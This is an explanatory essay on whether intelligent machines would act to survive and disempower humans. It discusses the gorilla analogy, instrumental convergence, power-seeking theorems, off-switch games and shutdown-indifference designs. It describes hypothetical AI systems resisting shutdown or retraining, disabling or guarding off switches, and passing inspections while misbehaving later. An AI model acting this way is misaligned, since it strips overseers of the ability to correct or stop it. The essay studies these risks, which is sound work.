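# Would an intelligent machine with a drive to survive compete with or dominate humans?

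## What is the argument, and where does the comparison with apes come from?

Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that machines more able than humans could put humans in the present position of chimpanzees and gorillas, whose survival depends on what a more capable species wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this worry its usual name, the gorilla problem. The problem is whether humans can keep control of their own affairs in a world with more intelligent machines. In the researchers' argument, a machine could threaten that control without malice. It would act to keep running because it could not achieve its goal once switched off, and in pursuing that goal it would take land, energy or decisions away from humans. Some critics doubt that anyone can build such a machine, some see no reason why it would act to stay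 switched on, and some expect human precautions to work.

### The terms

A survival drive is a tendency to act in ways that keep oneself existing or running, whatever causes it and whether or not any feeling comes with it. A hare that runs from a dog has one. A phone that switches to low-power mode when its battery runs down has one in only a very weak sense, although engineers put the tendency there and the phone presumably feels nothing.

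A final goal is something a person, animal or machine pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something they pursue because it helps them reach another goal. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* uses money as an example. People want very different things from life, but nearly all of them want money because it buys health care, education or travel. Staying alive can be either kind of goal. Most people want it for its own sake, but they also need to stay alive to reach their other goals, such as delivering a parcel.

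Sentience is the capacity to have feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as the pain that boiling water causes a person but not a saucepan.

A superintelligence is a machine far more able than humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. The chess program on a cheap phone beats every grandmaster, but it is not a superintelligence because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform people by the same margin in engineering, law, military planning and persuasion.

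Disempowerment is a lasting condition in which humans can no longer decide their own future, with extinction as the extreme case. A house cat lives in a similar condition. It may be warm, healthy and fond of its owner, but the owner decides whether it goes outdoors, whether it has kittens and when the vet puts it down.

### Competing, dominating and using

Edoardo Campanella retold the gorilla problem in the Taipei Times in 2024, writing that humans at some point crossed a threshold beyond which no other primates could "control or compete with them". Controlling humans is different from competing with them, and discussions of AI often mix in a third idea, using humans as resources.

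Two parties compete when both need something and there isn't enough for both. If two bakeries compete on one street, one can put the other out of business without ever controlling it. To dominate someone is to decide what happens to them, as parents do with toddlers, and this doesn't require a shortage. To use someone as a resource is to treat their body or labour as a means to an end, as a carter does with a horse. The carter has a reason to keep the horse alive, while a bakery has no such reason to keep its rival open.

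A machine might compete with people even if it needed nothing from them, for example by outbidding them for electricity. It might also dominate people while keeping them comfortable, by making all the decisions. The third outcome, using people, has the strictest condition, because it makes sense only where a person does the job more cheaply than a device built for it. Evidence for one outcome is often not evidence for another, and the people who developed the comparison with apes did not all have the same outcome in mind.

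### From horses and dogs to gorillas

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made a version of the comparison in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press signed "Cellarius", he treated machines as a new kingdom of life, which people improve by selecting among them as nature selects among animals. He did not mention apes, but wrote that humans would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought machines would dominate and use people, but he expected the arrangement to be fairly pleasant because machines would depend on people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. He argued that people treat their livestock kindly on the whole, and that machines would have the same motive to be kind to people.

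Butler thought this reassurance would last only until machines had reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, he returned to the idea with a warning that people might come to rank at least as far below their own creations as "the beasts of the field" rank below people.

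The mathematician Alan Turing used pigs and rats, rather than apes, as his comparison in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, part of a series of five by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found repeated reassurances in the surviving transcripts that the work was not leading to "electronic brains", though Turing was something of an exception. In his script, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing allowed that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats might also supersede humanity one day, but not for several million years, whereas the machine, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand.

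Turing worried about humans losing their rank at least as much as about machines harming them. Later readers have made the passage more ominous than it is. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), presents Turing as suggesting that we switch the machine off, without much faith that this would work. Turing does not go that far in the script. He supposes for the sake of argument that the switch works, and says that we would still feel humiliated.

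Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence to Turing's warning and to a paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor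 Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity* and that proved wrong. Good's famous passage gives a reason why the gap between machines and people might grow as wide as the gap between species, although it doesn't mention animals. A gap that wide would be much more worrying than a machine slightly better than its makers.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined robots that build and improve their own successors without human help. When that happens, he wrote, human DNA will have lost the evolutionary race to "a new kind of competition". The robots he imagined do not rule people or keep them as livestock. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be as smart as people by 2040 and would eventually "render us extinct in our present form", which he called the best thing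 people could hope for. He was optimistic because he expected the machines to grow out of humanity, share its goals and values, and count as its children, as he explained in *Robot* (1999), but without those shared values the same forecast would be a warning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas for the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the subject into academic discussion. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell wrote that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now wish they hadn't. He named the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Transpolitica quotes, he defines it as the problem of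 whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence.

In that passage, Russell says the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the human lineage about ten million years ago. Those ancestors were equally the ancestors of humans, so no gorilla ever made a human, let alone designed one. Supremacy is also different from autonomy, since a small country can run its own affairs without being supreme over any other. Campanella ends his article by ranking autonomy above supremacy, which seems right, because losing autonomy, rather than supremacy, is what disempowers people.

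In 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung used the comparison with chimpanzees more precisely. He defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, and he uses chimpanzees to explain what this means short of extinction. Whether chimpanzees survive, and how they live, depends on human goals. Humans form those goals without regard to what chimpanzees want, and chimpanzees have little or no influence over them. In Dung's analogy, disempowered humans would be in the same position relative to AI.

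Dung's own argument has five steps and a deadline of 2100:

- Humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering it. "Capable" is a strong word here: such an AI would succeed if it tried.
- Somebody will build it, because the commercial and military rewards are large and many actors will eventually have the means.
- At least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers did not want.
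- A misaligned system of this kind will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.
- If it tries, it succeeds. Given his definition of "capable", this is very nearly true by definition.

The conclusion follows if every step holds, so the question is how likely that is. If a reader gives each of the first four steps a probability of 80 percent, granted the ones before it, and accepts the last as a definition, the combined probability is about 41 percent. Dung treats a figure of this sort as a lower bound, since people might also build a dangerous machine on purpose. He also expects something worse than the life of a chimpanzee. Reversing Butler's reassurance, he argues that machines that do not rely on human labour would have little reason to keep people alive, so extinction is the most likely form this would take.

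### The five premises

Dung's steps leave trade, law and physical safeguards mostly inside the word "capable", where they are hard to examine. A division that brings them into the open runs as follows:

1. People can build machines more able than humans.
2. Those machines would act to keep existing.
3. To do so, they would need things that humans hold.
4. They could take those things against human resistance.
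5. Nothing else would stop them: neither their own values, nor trade and law, nor containment, which means physical, technical or human barriers that limit what a system can reach or affect.

Well-known critics have tended to reject one premise each, and Russell collects several of their objections in order to answer them. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, rejects premise 1, calling a race of superhuman robots probably impossible. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, rejects premise 2 and holds that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker both reject premise 5. Brooks thinks it impossible that a program could be clever enough to subvert society to achieve a goal people gave it, yet not understand the trouble it was causing them, while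 Pinker trusts the safety culture of advanced societies.

As for premise 1, in October 2026 no machine is better than humans at nearly all kinds of thinking. The best systems solve research-level problems in mathematics and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours, and they have improved quickly over the past two years. Forecasts of when a machine might reach that level still differ by decades. Physics doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In a talk that Amara transcribes, Bostrom points out that machines' ultimate limits on information processing lie far beyond those of biological tissue.

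The comparison with apes helps answer an objection to the very idea of such a machine, though it doesn't help settle whether people can build one. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, but that this has not protected them. So a species can lose its independence even if it is better at some tasks.

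The comparison supports premise 4 most strongly. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people control gorillas' future through tools, numbers and cunning. This is only one case, though, and by itself it does not show which human advantage gave people that control, or whether a machine would have it.

The comparison with gorillas gives premise 3 about half as much support. Dung notes that humans never had ruining gorillas as a final goal. They wanted space to live in and animals for their children to look at, and gorillas were harmed in the process. This shows how harm can occur without hostility. But people and gorillas are both large primates that live off fertile land, and the comparison doesn't show whether a machine's needs would overlap with human needs to the same degree.

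The comparison with apes gives only weak support to premise 5. Gorillas cannot sign a contract, bring a lawsuit or offer anything for sale, so their fate is poor evidence about creatures who can. They also could not choose what humans would want, inspect early humans for faults or switch them off. Campanella means it as a reproach when he says that people would be making their superior "not by accident, but by design", but designing a machine also gives people an opportunity to do these things. The comparison does show that the values of the stronger party matter a great deal, since some apes survive partly because some humans want them to.

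The comparison with apes doesn't support premise 2. Humans and gorillas inherited their drive to survive from the same ancestors, among whom animals that didn't try to survive mostly left no young. A machine has no such ancestry. Russell expects a machine to have the drive for a reason unrelated to apes, which is that a robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is dead.

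## Would an intelligent machine try to keep itself running?

Most machines with a goal that takes time to reach would share the coffee robot's reason to keep running, since staying on makes success more likely. Even LeCun does not dispute this. He disagrees with more worried researchers about how often this reason would outweigh everything else in a machine's goals, and how easily engineers could remove it.

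### From a goal to a survival drive

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, built the argument around a chess robot. Omohundro (2008) opened a conference paper by asking whether such a robot could do any harm. He answered that without special precautions it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He explained the reasoning in a short talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It runs roughly like this:

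1. The robot picks whichever action it predicts will best advance its goal, which is to play good chess.
2. It can predict what its actions will do to itself as well as to the chessboard.
3. A robot that is off plays no chess.
4. Between two otherwise equal actions, it therefore picks the one that leaves it running.

This reasoning does not depend on fear. It also gives the robot a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal, if the new goal would mean less chess.

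The argument depends most on step 1, because many machines don't choose actions this way. Omohundro defended the step with a theorem from economics that an agent can end up losing money or energy for nothing unless it acts as though it were maximising one consistent score. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying fares to travel from one to the next for ever. A machine able to rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove such flaws, so Omohundro expected powerful machines to become increasingly like the perfectly consistent agents of economic theory. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he mentions exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but he thinks they have little bearing on real systems.

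Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the argument into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is that a self-driving car does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals, including staying in existence, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will pursue them. About survival, Bostrom claimed only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that do not value it for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree".

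Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that takes willpower to resist. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

Software can also make exact copies of itself, and Bostrom thought this weakened the case for ordinary self-preservation. If a second copy with the same goal is running elsewhere, the first loses little when someone unplugs it. Such a system has reason to protect its goal instead. It might accept a power cut but resist retraining, which would leave the hardware running but replace the goal.

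Russell gave a simpler version of the same argument in a 2019 online exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the chance of interference is 1 percent, the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time when it leaves the person alone and every time when it presses the button. Because only fetching coffee is rewarded, the robot presses the button, and it would do so even if that raised its chance of success by only one in a million.

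Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, asked who had decided that this was the best plan. He said killing people invites retaliation, and humans might build other robots to guard against it. This risk can be added to the calculation. If pressing the button brings a 2 percent chance that somebody stops the robot, its chance of success falls to 98 percent and it leaves the person alone. Russell replied, correctly, that Zador had changed the problem, but real kitchens are more like Zador's version than Russell's. Russell's example shows that nothing in the goal itself would hold the robot back, and what the robot would do depends on how each option affects its chance of success. It might take a corridor where nobody is standing. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field round its switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one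 of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The argument therefore gives much more reason to expect easy, unobtrusive self-protection than violence.

### Does a machine need an evolutionary past?

LeCun and Zador had started that exchange with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay in Scientific American. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They also argued that intelligence is only a means to an end and doesn't produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They pointed to orangutans, which live largely alone, and to female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Pinker similarly says that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*).

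This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone would make a machine value survival as a final goal. It doesn't refute the instrumental argument, which doesn't depend on instinct. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes self-preserving behaviour to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions, rather than to an inner will to go on existing. The animal examples also concern domination rather than survival, and an orangutan that may have no interest in ruling other orangutans still avoids tigers.

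A machine could also acquire survival as a final goal without evolving. Bostrom observed that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives. A language model learns from writing by people who wanted to stay alive, and it might pick up a similar desire by imitation. Engineers might also deliberately build machines with bodily needs.

LeCun had better replies in the exchange itself. He pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. He is right, and designers can use the general point that the survival drive lasts only as long as the goal leaves something to do. But a lot of the work that companies want from machines, such as running a warehouse or defending a computer network, has no natural end.

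LeCun also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's goal, and incompetent not to have a way of adding more later. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many exceptions to list and that people have strong commercial reasons to release AI before they have made it safe. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once the harm became clear. Russell thought this proved his point, since a capable company had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as a correction that had worked. But the software had no means of resisting that correction. Omohundro's reasoning implies that a machine that could foresee such a change would have a reason to prevent it, so LeCun's remedy depends on engineers having already solved much of the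 problem.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Instrumental goals are less durable, because they disappear once they stop helping, but daily life suggests that they can be strong while they last. People get up at six for forty years to earn money that they want only for what it buys.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of current AI methods, moderated the exchange. He suspected that the two sides disagreed partly about how much safety was enough. He thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of getting machines' goals right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

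### How many goals favour staying on?

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, said in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* (written as TurnTrout) that the debaters had missed the main question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is a machine's best course, or that a machine learns to seek it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had given the first formal answer to the first half of that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

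Turner and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a simple model of a world that lists its states, the actions possible in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect as much reward as possible. They held the world fixed, varied the reward function, and asked how often the optimal policy avoids shutdown.

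A hypothetical robot at a junction can end up in the kitchen, in the garage, in the garden or switched off, and it stays wherever it ends up. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the journey makes no difference. If the value of each end state is drawn at random from the same range, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value. Shutdown is therefore best in one case out of four, and the robot avoids it in the other three. With a thousand end states, it would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of a thousand.

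The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different values, such as 9, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and only 6 of these give shutdown the highest value. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this count. Roughly, if one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a set of one, because nothing can happen to the robot afterwards.

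They also defined the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent can do from there. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in the "off" state averages 1/2, while one that can still choose the best of three states averages 3/4. By this measure, staying on gives the robot more power.

One example in the paper is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left leads to immediate death and a "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. For most reward functions, the best move is to stay alive, although most of those functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

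The result has limits, some of which Turner and colleagues state. It covers optimal behaviour in finite worlds, but training rarely produces a system that behaves optimally. It also depends on how much the machine cares about the future. A robot that cares only about the next step has no reason to choose the branch with more options further on, which expresses LeCun's point about delivered coffee mathematically. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold more widely, but admitted they did not yet formally understand when a power-seeking machine would disempower anyone else.

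Counting rearrangements is also a strange way to predict what a real machine will want, because nobody chooses a machine's goals at random. A company that makes robot lawnmowers, for example, can deliberately give a high value to the mower being off at dusk. Turner and colleagues conceded that designers try to specify good rewards, but thought it might still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible when a goal comes out of a training process that nobody fully understands, but not knowing which goal will come out doesn't show that every goal is equally likely.

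The argument also depends heavily on what counts as one end state. In the example, "off" is a single end state. But if the robot's goal concerns the kitchen rather than itself, the kitchen can end up in countless conditions after the robot is off, so counting end states no longer favours survival. The robot still has a reason to stay on, because it can then steer the kitchen towards the condition it values most. That reason weakens if somebody else will look after the kitchen just as well.

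In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random. He finds that a rational machine would then lean towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no such lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, reaches a related verdict in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. He raises five challenges to the leading theorems and denies that they establish the kind of power-seeking that would disempower humanity.

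Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals. But he thinks the idea may predict little, because which of two options gives more power often depends on the agent's goals. A pilot's licence, for example, gives more power than a law degree for some goals and less for others. He thinks the idea predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total power, since that much power helps with almost any goal. Survival is also easier to rank than most options, because being switched off is close to the worst outcome for most goals.

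Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a different doubt, about Omohundro's first step. She argues that a system can push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for new ways to keep it tidy, and it wouldn't guard its off switch unless somebody had included a reflex for that. Perfect maximising requires more computation than any physical machine can do, so every real system, including a person, falls short of it to some degree.

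Grace also expects buyers to prefer systems that stop well short of it, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. But Chin observes that an agent which gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, and that extreme persistence becomes resistance to correction. Customers want persistence, so developers will probably move some way along Grace's scale even if nobody wants to reach the end.

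### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes LeCun's premise on different grounds. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems are beginning to evolve, and that competition among companies and armies will favour selfish ones. Natural selection can act on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits, even if they have no genes or bodies.

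AI systems clearly vary. Developers train many models in different ways, and other people download some of them and adapt them to new uses.

AI models also inherit traits, in some respects more exactly than animals do, because a computer can copy a model without error. New models reuse code, training methods and often text from older ones. But ideas move between rival companies, so a model can have traits from several families of models at once.

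Models also differ in success. Some run in millions of copies while others disappear within a year, but people decide which ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this to domestication. Farmers slaughter aggressive rams instead of breeding them, and over many generations the flock becomes placid. If customers and developers reject systems that resist shutdown, selection works against a survival drive.

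But developers, like farmers breeding animals, can select only for what they notice, so a system that behaves well during inspections and badly afterwards would pass. Selection can also keep a model running in ways that nobody planned. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot, then restored it for paying customers within days after users who had grown attached to it protested. The model's manner had made people fond of it, and this kept it running without any effort on its part. Developers who train models to please users may reproduce that manner in later ones.

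The comparison with domestication fails if people stop choosing which AI systems multiply, for instance if the systems copy themselves across computers or decide which other systems to run. Computer viruses have copied themselves this way for decades without any intelligence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports a warning from two biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Hendrycks's three conditions already hold, but at present they mostly favour the systems that sell. His conclusion also requires that humans lose or give up control over which systems multiply.

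### The off-switch game

If a machine's survival drive comes from pursuing a goal with complete confidence, some doubt about the goal might weaken that drive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests this idea with a small mathematical model. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has a plan, which it can carry out at once, ignoring human oversight. It can also switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

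Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is better because the human blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm. This avoids a loss of 10 in 40 percent of cases, for an average gain of 4 over acting at once. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting is strictly the best choice if the human always judges correctly and the robot has any real doubt about whether the plan is good.

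Now suppose the human makes mistakes, blocking a fraction *e* of good plans and allowing the same fraction of bad ones. Good plans then contribute 6 − 6*e* to the expected value of waiting and bad plans subtract 4*e*, so waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 5, still far better than acting alone. At 40 percent it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better to ignore the human.

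The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. In general, if the plan is good with probability *p*, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better whenever *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*. The robot therefore defers only as long as it expects the human to err less often than it would itself. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan stops deferring once it expects the human to err more than one time in a hundred.

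This obedience doesn't come from respect for the human's right to decide, and it weakens as the machine becomes more confident, even if the confidence is misplaced. People would sometimes want a machine to behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might treat all humans as no more competent than the toddler to make that decision.

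Their fuller model lets the plan's value fall anywhere on a bell curve and assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's estimate of the plan's value, a measure of its uncertainty, and E[π′] is how sharply the human's willingness to allow a plan rises with that value. The second term multiplies the size of the robot's average estimate, |μ|, by Pr(C), the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the human is better for the robot when Δ is above zero, so the robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain or the human judges well, and less if it has a strong opinion about the plan.

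Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because in the model it is most useful when its doubt matches the evidence. If it is doubtful enough to accept correction in every case, it does less good for the people it serves, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the assumed pattern of mistakes, which it calls typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

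Another assumption, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops, is that the human has seen everything that matters. Suppose the robot knows from a sensor reading that its plan is good, but the human can't see the reading and would sensibly switch it off. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10, so the robot ignores the human even though the human's judgement is sound. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot able to learn about human wishes from other sources could also disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that if programmers get the robot's initial beliefs wrong, it can have no incentive to obey at all, and those are the cases in which people would most want a switch that works.

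### Machines that accept shutdown

Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the machine accepts shutdown whatever it thinks of human judgement. Nate Soares and three co-authors studied one in *Corrigibility* (2015). Suppose a cleaning robot expects 10 points for finishing its work. If shutdown earns it 0, it gains by blocking the off button. If shutdown earns it 15, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by scaring them. The designers therefore set the shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on, so that it gains nothing by either preventing or causing a press.

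A robot that is indifferent to being switched off won't fight for control of its off button, but it won't look after the button either. It has no reason to mend a loose wire to the button, or to leave the wire alone if the copper would be useful elsewhere. It might also build a second robot without a button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this approach can at best produce a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

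Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower problem that arises during training. If people often stop a robot when it goes outdoors, it may learn to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong found that some learning methods can still learn the behaviour they would have learned without interruptions, as long as the interruptions stay within certain limits. Their result doesn't show what a capable robot would do if it expected to be stopped.

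In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when this sets back their other goals, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more of those goals to do so. He has tried to find a more robust alternative to indifference, because a small bonus upsets it. If a robot is exactly indifferent between running for one hour and running for two, one extra clean window in the second hour is enough to make it prefer two, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

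Thornley proposes that the robot should have no preference between lives of different lengths, while still preferring more cleaning to less within a life of a given length. People sometimes lack preferences in this way. Someone who can't choose between a career in medicine and one in music usually won't choose medicine just because the hospital adds a pound to the salary. Similarly, the robot would not give something up for a longer life just to get the extra clean window.

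In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The reward shrank each time an agent repeated its choice of whether to delay shutdown. The agents learned to make that choice at random, and they collected coins efficiently whichever option they chose.

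However, a grid of a few squares is much simpler than an office. A more capable system might learn to vary its choices during training without acquiring the gap in its preferences that the variation is supposed to reflect. Because the design only stops a robot from making sacrifices to avoid shutdown, it gives little protection when avoiding shutdown requires no sacrifice or is a side effect of work the robot would do anyway.

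## Does it matter whether the machine can feel?

The coffee robot protects itself because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, and it can work that out without feeling anything. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, wants to build a machine that would keep itself going because running low on power would feel bad. Survival would then be a final goal for the machine, and people would have to ask what they may do to it to protect themselves.

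### Feeling as a gauge of survival

Solms set out his theory in *The Hidden Spring* (2021), and *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machines. The theory starts from homeostasis, which means keeping one's inner states within the range needed to go on existing. A human body, for example, has to stay at about 36.5 to 37.5 °C. Most of this regulation requires no feeling. An overheated mammal sweats or pants by reflex, and this usually cools it down.

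Reflexes fail in situations that evolution did not prepare an animal for. Solms and colleagues imagine animals trapped in a burning building, where ordinary breathing no longer keeps their blood gases in balance. Without feelings, the animals would try things more or less at random, and only the lucky ones would get out. An animal that feels itself suffocating can notice that the feeling gets worse in one direction and better in another, and change course before it dies. In Solms's view, the function of feeling is to register how far the animal is from the states it needs and whether its latest action has helped.

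Different needs must also feel different. In PRISM's *Engineering Consciousness*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Solms said that 8 out of 10 of thirst and 8 out of 10 of sleepiness do not add up to 16 out of 20 of "total need". If they did, a long sleep would halve the total, but the sleeper would still die of thirst. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) includes Kevin Mitchell's point that thirst and tiredness both feel bad, but an animal has to be able to tell them apart. An animal also can't act on every need at once, so it feels only the one that matters most at the time. For example, a lecturer with a full bladder may not notice it until the lecture ends.

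Solms's evidence comes from the brain. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. Cats without a cortex, the outer part of the brain used for most thinking, still react emotionally, and children born without a cortex giggle when tickled. Solms admits that these reactions might be reflexes without feeling, but adds that electrically stimulating the brainstem produces intense feelings in patients. This is fairly good evidence that feeling in humans depends on the brainstem, but it doesn't show that homeostasis in a machine would produce feelings.

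### An agent with three needs

Solms's team has built a software agent to test the theory. It lives in a grid world and must meet three needs to go on existing. The locations of the resources on the grid change through four seasons, so a square that is useful in one season may be useless in the next. The agent can climb a hill to look over the grid and work out which season it is in. The team is also making a virtual-reality version in which human volunteers report how they feel as they move around.

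The agent compares its needs with the opportunities around it, picks the need that seems most pressing, and selects the plan it predicts will work best. It then compares the result with its prediction and adjusts. This design is based on active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to keep its "free energy" low. Solms describes free energy roughly as average prediction error.

The agent has no direct access even to its own simulated body. At each step it receives a few readings and sends back an action. It has to infer everything else, so it can be wrong about whether it has met a need. Solms and colleagues call this barrier a Markov blanket, and they think it gives the agent a point of view, because things can differ from how they seem to the agent. They identify the agent's feelings with its changing confidence that it will survive.

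In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and machine consciousness chose hedonic place preference as the single test that would best persuade them that a non-human was conscious. Zebrafish that have received cocaine or morphine in one part of a tank spend more time there, although the drugs don't feed them, and an obvious explanation is that they like the feeling. The equivalent for the agent would be a place with signals that used to accompany relief but no longer do. Solms and colleagues do not report running this test, but they predict that the agent would keep returning to the place until its real need grew too large to overlook.

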